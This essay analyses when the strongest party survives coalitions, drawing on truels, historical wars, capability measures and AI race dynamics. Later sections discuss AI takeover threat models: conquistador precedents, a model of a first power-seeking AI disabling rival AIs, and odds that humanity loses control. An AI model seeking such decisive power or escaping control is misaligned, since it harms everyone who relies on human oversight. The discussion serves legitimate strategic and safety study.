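A few scholars answered that states were balancing in a milder form, which T. V. Paul and Robert Pape called "soft balancing" in 2005. They argued that states were obstructing American policy by means other than military alliances. A 2020 review of *Restraining Great Powers*, Paul's later book on the subject, credits him with starting an important debate. Critics reply that the term only renames ordinary diplomatic friction. They have a point, because a theory that counts every disagreement with the leader as balancing is almost impossible to disprove.

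The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the size of its lead protected the United States, opposition should grow as China catches up. If restraint protected it, opposition should grow when the United States threatens or coerces other states, even if its lead stays the same. Both changes have now happened to some degree, so the explanations are hard to tell apart.

Scholars disagree about how large the United States' lead still is. In 2023, Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the United States remained safely above China and far above everyone else. A reply published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that the United States was still the most powerful country but argued that Brooks and Wohlforth's own measures showed the unipolar period was over. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts Russia as a third great power. If that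 is correct, China and Russia's growing cooperation against the United States is what we would expect in a truel. If Russia is too weak to count, the contest is closer to a duel in which China has a useful ally.

The disagreement also affects policy. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, says that supporters of primacy think American dominance is stable, while supporters of restraint expect it to overextend the country and provoke balancing.

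Events in 2025 gave some support to both Walt and the theorists of buck-passing. In June, NATO's members agreed to raise their defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. This meant a large military build-up for the European members, but it was aimed mainly at Russia, which is closer to them and weaker than the United States, the world's strongest state and their ally. The same year, the United States imposed new tariffs on nearly all its trading partners at once. China retaliated, while Japan and the European Union negotiated separate deals instead of resisting together.

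## Weaker parties that won, and how well measured strength predicts victory

States combine against the strongest only some of the time, and the strongest sometimes wins even when they do. The strongest state lost in all four wars described below. Unlike in many truels, the weakest party did not always gain the most. Some of the weakest allies gained little, and one lost its independence to its partner.

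### Antigonus at Ipsus

When Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE, his generals began a long fight over his empire. By 302 BCE five rulers remained. Antigonus, the strongest, held most of what is now Turkey and Syria, and his son Demetrius was conquering Greece. Cassander ruled Macedon, Lysimachus ruled Thrace, Ptolemy ruled Egypt, and Seleucus ruled the lands from Babylon eastwards.

Cassander was the first in danger and asked for peace. Antigonus insisted on complete surrender, so Cassander turned to the other three, who could expect similar treatment later. Lysimachus marched into Antigonus's territory with some of Cassander's troops and avoided a major battle until Seleucus could join him. Ptolemy invaded southern Syria, but went home after hearing a false report that Antigonus had won. Antigonus called Demetrius back from Greece, which saved Cassander.

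Even without Ptolemy's army, the coalition was just strong enough to defeat Antigonus at Ipsus, in modern Turkey, in 301 BCE. Plutarch, writing about four centuries later, gives Antigonus 80,000 men and the allies slightly fewer, but the allies had 400 elephants to Antigonus's 75. Demetrius's cavalry chased its opponents too far, the elephants blocked its way back, and Antigonus died in the battle.

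Lysimachus and Seleucus, whose armies had done the fighting, took most of Antigonus's land. Ptolemy kept southern Syria despite missing the battle. Cassander kept Macedon but gained little else, and Demetrius took it from his heirs within seven years. In 281 BCE Seleucus defeated Lysimachus, who died in the battle. Ptolemy's family, which had risked the least, ruled Egypt until 30 BCE and outlasted all the others. Antigonus's family also recovered from its defeat. His grandson regained Macedon in the 270s, and his descendants held it for another century.

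### Cortés, the Tlaxcalans and the Aztec empire

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, the Aztec empire was the strongest power in the region. Its long-standing enemy was Tlaxcala, a smaller state that the empire surrounded but had never conquered. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then decided the Spaniards were more useful as allies.

Cortés lost many men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520. The Tlaxcalans could probably have killed the survivors, but they sheltered them instead. Some other cities joined the revolt against the empire, some stayed loyal, and a few changed sides more than once. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats, and the city fell in August. Estimates of his native allies run from 80,000 to 200,000, and of the Aztec forces from 80,000 to 300,000.

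Native soldiers made up at least 98% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, but Spain ended up ruling Mexico. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges but lost their independence. They had correctly identified the strongest power in Mexico, but they could not know how many more Spaniards would come or what European diseases would do to the population.

Cortés's conquest of Mexico interests people who study whether an AI system could seize power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses it in a 2020 post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, alongside Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Incas and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Cortés is a good counterexample on a regional scale,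 since most of the soldiers who fought on his side belonged to his allies.

However, smallpox also spread through Mexico between the retreat and the siege, killing the new Aztec emperor and a large part of the population. It killed Cortés's allies too, but it hardly affected the Spaniards, many of whom were immune. We therefore can't tell from this case how much Cortés owed to diplomacy and how much to disease.

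### The coalitions against Napoleon

After Napoleon took power in France in 1799, he defeated four coalitions and lost to the next two. France had the strongest army in Europe for most of this time, while Britain controlled the seas and paid other states to fight.

Napoleon's early opponents rarely fought him together, so he never had to beat all the great powers of the continent at once. In 1805 Austria and Russia went to war with him while Prussia stayed neutral and then accepted Hanover, a German territory of the British king, as a reward. In 1806 Prussia fought, but Austria was neutral and the Russian army was too far away to prevent Prussia's defeat. In 1809 Austria attacked, with Russia formally on France's side.

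That changed after Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 and lost most of an army of more than half a million, including contingents from Prussia and Austria. Prussia changed sides in early 1813 and Austria followed that August. The allies agreed to retreat from any army that Napoleon led in person and to attack his marshals instead. The truel leaves out this kind of target choice, in which the attackers aim at the weaker parts of the strongest party. At Leipzig in October, more than 350,000 allied soldiers defeated about 200,000 under Napoleon. He abdicated in April 1814, returned the following year and lost again at Waterloo.

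Prussia, the weakest of the four main allies, gained the Rhineland and a large part of Saxony. Smaller states did worse. The victors gave Genoa to Sardinia and Venice to Austria, although both had been independent republics until the 1790s. France lost its conquests but remained a great power. In January 1815, nine months after Napoleon's abdication, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Prussia and Russia.

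### Japan and the two sides in China

The war in China from 1937 comes closest to a real truel, because the Japanese, the Chinese Nationalists and the Chinese Communists all fought one another. Japan had the best army. The Nationalists under Chiang Kai-shek had nearly two million soldiers, many of them poorly trained and equipped. The Communists under Mao Zedong had fewer than 100,000.

Before 1937 Chiang concentrated on the Communists, his weakest rival. Even after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, he wanted to defeat them before resisting Japan, and by 1935 he nearly had. In December 1936 two of his own generals kidnapped him and pressed him to stop the civil war. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, mention that Mao later credited his success to allying with a lesser enemy against the most immediate threat.

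Japan mostly attacked the Nationalists, who lost many of their best troops at Shanghai in 1937 and faced another huge offensive in 1944. The Communists fought mainly as guerrillas and spread through the countryside behind Japanese lines. They launched one large offensive, in 1940. Japan's retaliation shrank the main Communist army by about a quarter, and the Communists did not try again. By then, the alliance between the Nationalists and Communists had partly broken down. In January 1941 Nationalist troops destroyed the headquarters force of another Communist army, and Chiang kept several hundred thousand soldiers in the north-west to contain the Communists.

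The United States, rather than either Chinese side, did most to defeat Japan, and the Soviet Union joined the war against it in August 1945. By then the Communists claimed more than 900,000 regular soldiers. When full civil war resumed in 1946, the Nationalists still outnumbered them by more than three to one. Yet by the end of 1949 the Communists held the mainland and Chiang had fled to Taiwan.

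The weakest party in 1937 thus won in 1949, which fits the truel. But each shooter's accuracy in the truel is fixed, whereas the Communists grew roughly tenfold while their two rivals wore each other down. The Soviets also helped the Communists get captured Japanese weapons in Manchuria. Historians disagree about how far the Communists deliberately avoided fighting Japan, and a weak army might have had to fight as they did anyway.

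### How well the cases fit the truel

The cases meet the five conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Antigonus | Aztec empire | Napoleon | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three parties can harm one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each can choose its target | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| They can see who is stronger | Yes | Only locally | Yes | Yes |
| The strongest's rivals gain by removing it first | Yes | At first | Not all thought so until 1813 | Chiang doubted it until 1936 |
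| No party can beat all the others together | Yes, narrowly | Yes, at least after smallpox | Yes | Yes |

The least reliable condition here is that the other parties gain from the leader's removal. Prussia in 1805 preferred Hanover to a war against France. Chiang feared that the Communists would grow, and they eventually did. In a truel, the middle player wants to face the weakest in the final duel, but this is a good plan only if the weakest stays weak.

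The truel also leaves out what victors take from the defeated. Seleucus and Lysimachus gained most at first because their armies occupied Antigonus's land. Spain gained most in Mexico because it could send reinforcements and its allies couldn't. An ally that is weak when the war ends cannot enforce its share, however much it contributed.

All four of these cases are here because the leader lost, so they can't show how often leaders lose. If the strongest party had won 80 out of 100 similar wars, a writer looking for upsets would still have 20 to choose from. That writer would leave out Qin's conquest of its six rivals and Napoleon's wars against the first four coalitions, because the strongest party won them. Kokotajlo similarly warns in the post that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that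 reading more of the history did not change the overall opinion. Further reading about the same conquests can correct the details, but it can't show how often small expeditions failed.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

The political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft avoids this problem in *How the Weak Win Wars* by selecting wars based on the sides' relative strength, regardless of who won. He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and includes a war if the halved figure is still at least five times the opponent's. A side can be a state or a coalition.

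The threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, and countries with more people usually have more soldiers. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy has about ten times its enemy's power by this measure, or about five times after halving.

The stronger side won 71.5% of the 200 wars from 1800 to 2003, but its share of victories fell steadily:

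| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

The last figure comes from 21 victories in 43 wars. With so few cases, it could easily be 10 or 15 points too high or too low, so it doesn't show that the stronger side has become more likely to lose than to win. But the fall from 88% is too large to dismiss as chance.

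Deciding who won is also a matter of judgment. The figures imply that the two wars after 1999, in Afghanistan and Iraq, both count as victories for the stronger side. That was reasonable when the book appeared in 2005, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Counting the Afghan war as a defeat for the stronger side would change the overall figure by only half a percentage point.

In a random-order duel, a player with five times its opponent's marksmanship wins 83% of the time. The stronger sides in these wars won less often than that overall, even though all of them had an advantage of at least five to one. Population and troop numbers therefore don't affect the chance of winning in the way marksmanship does, and there are several explanations for the difference.

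Arreguin-Toft argues that the strategies the two sides choose matter more than their initial power. If both fight conventional battles, or both avoid them, the stronger side usually wins. A weak side does better if it meets a conventional attack with guerrilla warfare, since it can then drag out the war until its opponent gives up. According to a French defence ministry summary of the book, *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), the stronger side won 77% of 151 wars in which the two sides used the same kind of approach, but only 36% of 22 in which they used opposite kinds. The gap is wide, but 22 wars is a small sample, and states don't choose strategies at random. A side that can sustain a guerrilla war may have mountains, popular support or patience that would have helped it anyway.

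Other scholars attribute the trend to politics. Democracies may fight such wars less ruthlessly than authoritarian states, and fewer strong states are now authoritarian. Arreguin-Toft replies that governments change in wartime. For example, democracies restrict civil liberties, and Stalin restored some of the Orthodox church's standing. Nationalism may also have made conquered peoples more willing to die for independence.

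Support from third parties may also explain why weaker sides won, though Arreguin-Toft mentions this only in a footnote. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in so many conflicts that, on this argument, few were really unequal. North Vietnam received Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the Afghan rebels of the 1980s received American ones. A measure that counts only the fighters' own people and soldiers makes such a side look weaker than it is.

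These wars are weak evidence about whether the strongest survives. Most had only two sides, so they can't show whether rivals unite against the strongest. And when a great power loses a distant war, it usually withdraws. The United States lost in Vietnam but remained the strongest state in the world. A weak opponent may lose everything if defeated, which gives it a reason to fight longer.

Wars are also a biased sample of conflicts. A weak state that expects to lose will often give in without fighting, so its defeat never enters the data. The weak sides that do fight are disproportionately those with some reason for hope. The record of wars therefore probably understates how often the stronger side gets its way.

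### How good the standard index is

Most research on war uses a broader measure, the Composite Indicator of National Capability. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is its average share of the world total across the six. To compare two countries, researchers commonly use the capability ratio, which divides one country's score by the sum of both. This ratio has the same form as a/(a + b), the chance that the first player wins a random-order duel.

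But Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes ended. These disputes are confrontations between states that involve the threat, display or use of force.

They then used machine learning to build another measure from the same underlying data, estimating from past disputes how each of the six components affected the result instead of averaging them. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates the probability of each outcome if two particular states come into conflict. It predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio. When they replaced the ratio with this score in 18 earlier studies, the models usually fit better, including on data that had not been used to estimate them.

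Averaging can hide large differences in military strength. In an invented example, country A has 20% of the world's total population and of its urban population, but only 2% of its soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. Country B has 8% of each. Both average 8%, so they count as equals in the capability ratio, although B has four times as many soldiers and four times the military spending.

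Strength matters more than the ratio's failure suggests, because another way of combining the same six numbers predicted outcomes much better. But the ratio improved on guessing so little that ten times its improvement may still not be large, and a score built from national totals leaves out leadership, strategy and morale. Many disputes also end without a clear winner, and there is no obvious way to predict which ones will from a single ratio.

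*The Balance of Power and War* attaches less importance to the choice of measure, because the rival measures are strongly correlated and switching between them is unlikely to change most research findings much. One measure could still forecast far better than another. States with larger populations may generally have larger armies, but when two particular states are about to fight, the one with more people may have the smaller army. The chapter also shows that results in this field can be fragile. In one analysis of which states start confrontations, power makes a state more likely to start one. In another analysis of the same data, confrontations are less likely when one state in a pair is much stronger than the other. In both, the effect of the power ratio on the chance of conflict is negligible in practice.

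### Who fights on which side

A comparison between two states also leaves out any allies that join them. About 40% of interstate wars in the past two centuries involved more than two states.

In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Benjamin Graham, Erik Gartzke and Christopher Fariss (2015) used data on wars and lesser disputes from 1816 to 2000 to try to explain why democracies tend to win their wars. They found that democracies fight in larger coalitions, and that states in larger coalitions are more likely to win major contests. Accounting for coalition size removed most of democracies' apparent advantage, and all of it in some versions of the analysis. They suggest that democracies may find it easier to recruit partners because the gains they fight for are easier to share without reducing what each ally gets.

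Some of the link between coalition size and victory may exist because states like to join the side that is already winning. Argentina declared war on Germany in March 1945, six weeks before the German surrender. It made the winning coalition larger without contributing much to the victory. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the figures how much one more ally would improve a state's chances.

Nor can the forecaster simply add up the allies' strength. In Niou and Zeigler's model, three parties divide their resources between fighting and production, and the winners take what the losers have not spent on fighting. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the fighting effort. Two parties form an alliance against the third, which holds a share *w* of all the resources. If the allies trust each other, the model's equations imply that they win with probability

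(1 + *w*)/3

provided that *w* is neither very small nor very large. When all three parties are equal, *w* is 1/3 and the alliance wins only 44% of the time, despite having twice its opponent's resources. Each ally hopes that the other will do more of the fighting, so together they spend 30% of their resources on it. The third party has nobody to rely on and spends 74%.

The formula also implies, oddly, that the alliance does better against a richer opponent. If the third party holds half of all the resources, the alliance's chance of winning rises to 50%, because the allies have more to seize and less of their own to preserve. In this model, a leader becomes more likely to lose as its share grows, although it would still rather face allies who each leave the fighting to the other than allies who don't.

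In Niou and Zeigler's next model, the allies worry about fighting each other after the war. This makes them commit more to the war and free-ride less, which improves their chances of winning it. The weaker ally also commits a larger proportion of its resources than the stronger one. China is an awkward case for the prediction that allies commit more, because the Nationalists and the Communists expected to fight each other, and Chiang responded by keeping troops away from the Japanese front. The model assumes that contributing to the war also strengthens an ally's claim to the spoils, but an ally that loses soldiers in the common war has fewer for the next one.

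*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) combines a model of this kind with data on real disputes. It also concludes that free-riding and competition between partners keep a coalition's power from equalling the sum of its members' power. Differences in population and economy explain more of how effectively countries fight than their form of government does. Even the effect of a coalition's size on deterrence is uncertain. In *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) model a great power that defends the status quo with several partners. Adding members or capabilities can make a challenger less or more likely to attack, depending on how far the great power dominates the coalition.

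Strength is still worth measuring. The stronger side won more than seven in ten of Arreguin-Toft's wars, and Carroll and Kenkel got much better forecasts from the same national statistics that had seemed nearly useless. But anyone who forecasts from each party's own strength has to assume who will fight on which side, and how hard. Antigonus had the larger army at Ipsus by Plutarch's count, and his advantage would have been far greater if Seleucus had stayed out of the war.

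## How large a lead makes the strongest safe

A leader is safe once it can beat all its rivals together. In the coalition models, this took just over half of all the power, because the stronger side always won. When luck affects the outcome, as in a truel, a leader needs much more than half.

The ordinary truel can't show how much stronger than the others a player must be to be safe, because no player can hit more than 100% of the time. But only the ratios between the players' marksmanship matter, so we can treat marksmanship as a rate with no upper limit, such as successful attacks per year.

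### Beating everyone at once

Suppose the leader has a rate of a and faces n rivals, each with a rate of 1, who all attack it. Every successful attack removes its target. While all the rivals are standing, the next successful attack is the leader's with probability a/(a + n). After that, n − 1 rivals remain, and the leader scores the next hit with probability a/(a + n − 1). It needs n hits in a row, because one hit against it is fatal. Its chance of surviving is therefore

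P = aⁿ/((a + 1)(a + 2)...(a + n))

With two rivals, a leader twice as strong as each of them survives with probability 4/12, or one in three, and each rival has the same chance. To have an even chance of surviving, the leader must be about 3.6 times as strong as each rival, which is the solution to a² = 3a + 2, where a is the ratio of the leader's strength to each rival's.

The table gives the strength a leader needs, as a multiple of each rival's:

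| Number of rivals | To match each rival's chance | For an even chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 28 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 56 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 13 | 93 |

The lead required for an even chance of winning grows roughly with the square of the number of rivals. Against ten rivals, the leader must be about 76 times as strong as each of them. A leader 13 times as strong as each of four rivals has 76% of the total strength but still loses half the time.

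At the leads in the table, a rival does better by removing the strongest player than by leaving it alone, unlike some players in the four-player truel. If the leader is 7.6 times as strong as each of three rivals, a rival that removes it becomes one of three equals, with a 33% chance of surviving. If the rival removes one of the other two instead, its chance is 15%.

The formula assumes that the leader is as easy to hit as anyone else. A leader twice as hard to hit would need only half the lead. The formula also assumes that the rivals attack together. A leader that could fight four rivals one at a time, as Qin mostly did, would need to be only 5.3 times as strong as each for an even chance, instead of 13.

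The truel also leaves out the way wars wear armies down gradually. In Frederick Lanchester's 1916 model, an army's losses depend on how many enemy units are firing at it and how effective each one is. In *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (2018), Kress, Lin and MacKay extended the model to any number of sides and found that either one side can defeat all the others combined, or all sides wear one another down until nobody is left. To defeat n rivals that each have as many units as it does, the leader needs units more than n² times as effective as theirs, which means more than 4 times against two rivals and 16 times against four. If all sides' units are equally effective, the leader needs more units than all its rivals combined.

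The prediction of mutual destruction depends on Kress and colleagues' assumption that each side values its enemies' losses as well as its own survival. When each side cares only about reducing its own losses, the weakest regains the advantage it has in a truel.

Fighting rivals separately also makes a large difference in attrition models. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, describes an army facing an enemy with half as many units, each three times as effective. The larger army wins if everyone fights at once. If the smaller army can fight the larger one's two halves one after the other, the smaller army wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

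### A lead measured in time

A party may also be ahead because it started earlier. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful, power-seeking AI would disable later ones before they could protect themselves. Their basic model has two AIs and depends on three lengths of time:

- The lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's.
- The attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival.
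- The defence time is how long the second AI needs to protect itself.

The first AI prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time

Otherwise both survive. The time an AI takes to become capable of attacking or defending cancels out, because it is the same for both AIs in the model.

Suppose the second AI becomes capable 60 days after the first, the attack takes 6 days and the defence takes 3. The first AI strikes on day 6, counting from the day it becomes capable. Its rival could not have been protected until day 63, so the world becomes unipolar. Now suppose the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence still takes 3. The second AI is protected by day 18, before the attack is ready on day 30, so the world stays multipolar.

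The same head start can therefore be decisive or useless, depending on how long an attack takes. The first AI can win even with almost no lead if attacking is quicker than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this may be true of cyberattacks when both sides invest little, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. With more investment, a defender might find and fix nearly all the flaws.

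Additional rivals make it harder for the leader to win, because it has to disable each one before that rival is protected and may have to divide its resources among the attacks. Suppose an attack on one rival takes 20 days, the lag is 30 days and the defence takes 10, so a rival is protected after 40 days. The leader can defeat a single rival in that time. If it faces three, and splitting its resources makes each attack take three times as long, it needs 60 days, and all three rivals are protected before the attacks finish.

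Rivals pose much less danger to the leader in this model than in a truel, where any of them might get the next shot. A trailing AI can succeed against the leader only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AIs don't bargain with one another, which rules out coalitions, and that a finished defence stops every later attack. These assumptions fit new AI systems better than states, which already have armies, allies and in some cases nuclear weapons.

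### Why a few months might be enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of a decisive six-month lead. In the example, an AI takes nine months to get from human-level ability to a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement. It needs three more months to become a strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the leading project reaches that level three months before the next one reaches the crossover.

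Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model implies that this late acceleration makes no difference, since it doesn't change the lag, the attack time or the defence time. But they get this result by assuming that the two sides' capabilities don't affect whether an attack succeeds. They accept that the result may not hold if capabilities do affect the odds, which seems likely in most real conflicts.

Bostrom's example works because progress speeds up. If capability grows by the same factor every year, a lead of a fixed number of months always gives the same ratio of capability, and faster growth makes that ratio larger. *METR Time Horizons* discusses estimates by METR, an AI evaluation group, of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

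If strength in a conflict grew tenfold a year, a developer would need a head start of 6.6 months to be 3.6 times as strong as each of two rivals, and 13.4 months to be 13 times as strong as each of four. If strength grew threefold a year, the developer would need head starts of about 14 and 28 months. A longer time horizon may not bring a proportional gain in power to harm rivals, so these figures only illustrate how much the required head start depends on the growth rate.

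In AI 2027, the leader speeds up because its AI systems do more and more of its research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model by the same forecasters, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. They shortened their forecasts again in November 2026.

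Research at one leading developer has since sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

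If only the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If its rivals double their speed too, they stay the same number of months behind, but each month represents twice as much progress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic is not the only developer speeding up.

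To make its owner safe, a capable AI must also give the owner power over others. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The war shows what better weapons can do to a large army, but it is poor evidence that a technological lead can defeat several rivals at once, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and fought alone against a coalition.

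### Why it might not be

A leader gains from self-improvement only if it can complete several rounds before its rivals catch up. If training a new model takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead may not finish even one round. Besides better ideas for training, the leader needs more chips and electricity, which take months or years to obtain. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, which would slow the leader and let its rivals catch up.

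METR's findings weaken this argument somewhat. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a year without such a bottleneck falls far short of the repeated, rapid gains needed to turn a close race into an overwhelming lead.

Even a much more capable AI would need time to use its advantage. A cyberattack that corrupted a rival's models might take days or weeks, but the rival would have its own capable AI to defend against it. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take years, and by then the other developers could have equally capable AI.

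The leader's rivals could also combine. A leader that grows in proportion to its size could eventually overwhelm any one of them, even without a sudden breakthrough. This pattern is common in strategy games, and when there are several players, the others usually gang up on whoever is far ahead. AI systems or their owners could do the same, provided that together they could still match the leader.

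However, a coalition takes time to form, and a fast enough leader might beat all its rivals before they acted. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers how this might go between the United States and China. If the United States took months to years to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected leap, perhaps from a major algorithmic discovery, could catch China unprepared, though steady progress so far makes that less likely.

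Governments may need longer than this suggests. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that foreign governments first carried out inspections two years after a defector revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. It suggests that a leader caught pursuing superintelligence might similarly placate its rivals with minor concessions for a few months and use the time to finish building it.

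Nuclear weapons give rivals some protection even if they react late. A state that wants to dominate a nuclear power has to disable that power's whole arsenal before any of it can be fired. IAPS thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this, partly because states can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. AI companies have no such deterrent, so a lead too small to defeat a nuclear-armed state could still be enough to defeat another AI company.

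Nobody has reliable odds for any of this, but *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* offers one set of guesses. It gives a 17% chance that one country will end up in control, a 25% chance that power will stay divided, and a 58% chance that humanity will be destroyed or lose control, mostly to AI.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The two leading developers are roughly level. In November 2026, Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* gave the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 174. Leads have also been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but the next longest lead lasted a little over three months.

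Other groups are further behind. Epoch AI finds that the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models' output.

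If strength grew tenfold a year, a three-month lead would make a developer 1.8 times as strong as its rivals. Against two such rivals, it would survive 30% of the time and each rival 35%. A seven-month lead would make it 3.8 times as strong and raise its chance of survival to 52%. On these assumptions, the typical American lead over China would be just enough for an even chance against two equal rivals, and the leads among top American developers would be far too small.

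Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is less reassuring for the developers near the top. When the lag is close to zero, the outcome depends on whether attacking is quicker than defending. If it is, a tiny lead could be decisive. For a United States attack on China to succeed, it would have to take less than about seven months plus the time China needs to defend itself. There are no measurements of how long such an attack would take.

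The gaps are uncertain too. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models weeks or months apart and that two models rarely have the same score. The measured lag therefore depends on whether an analyst matches a trailing model to the next better American model or the next worse one. Undisclosed capabilities add to the uncertainty.

A lag can also change when the leader changes pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or training on American models' output. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, so their lag would shrink more slowly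 than a simple count of months suggests.

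## What happens when AI agents play games with many sides

Researchers have begun testing AI agents in games where several players can team up against one. The most capable models have mostly done well. But few of these games let players see who is strongest, so they are a weak test of whether agents would attack a leader they could recognise.

### Voting one another out

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) describes a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven language models play under invented names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another to talk to privately, gives a speech to the whole group and votes secretly to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two.

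Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when an average player would win one in seven, or 14%. Some of the other results were:

| Model | Games | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 152 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 249 | 77 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 254 | 68 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 268 | 58 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 270 | 37 | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 289 | 22 | 8% |

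The pool of opponents changed over time, so small differences between these percentages mean little, but GPT-5.5's lead is far too large to dismiss. The lead came partly from surviving the votes before the jury's decision. A winner must first reach the last two, so GPT-5.5 survived all five votes in at least 45% of its games, compared with the 29% expected if eliminations were random.

These results don't establish that the strongest player was safe, because Murphy's measure of strength comes from the same wins. Each model gets a skill score, and its chance of winning a game is its score divided by the total for all seven players. (This is also the formula for a truel in which everyone picks targets at random.) GPT-5.5 ranks first with a score of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 is second with 3.10. If the other players had recognised the most capable model and voted it out first in every game, it would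 have received a low score, and the ranking would not have shown that the strongest player was losing. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare the wins with a capability index based on other tests.

A rough substitute is to compare successive models from one company, since newer ones are usually more capable. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 won 19%, 21% and 22% of their games. GPT-5.4 won slightly less often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.5 won much more often than either. Capability seems to help. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than an average player here, although it was among the best in another game described below.

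The invented names also protect the leader, GPT-5.5, because other players could vote against it only for how it played, not for its reputation. In a sample game Murphy published, two players agreed in the first round to vote against whoever gave the weakest or most evasive speech, which is the opposite of targeting the strongest opponent. This is only one game, and players may not give their real reasons, but voters who punish bad arguments will tend to keep the best arguers. Murphy also warns that the models got no reward for winning and might behave differently if more were at stake.

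Even without names, jurors favoured finalists from their own company. When the two finalists came from different companies, a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own. The preference was strongest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points, and weakest for Anthropic's, at 3.7 points, which could be chance. Jurors may have recognised a familiar style, or may have found arguments like their own more convincing. Murphy points out that this undermines the scoring, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing.

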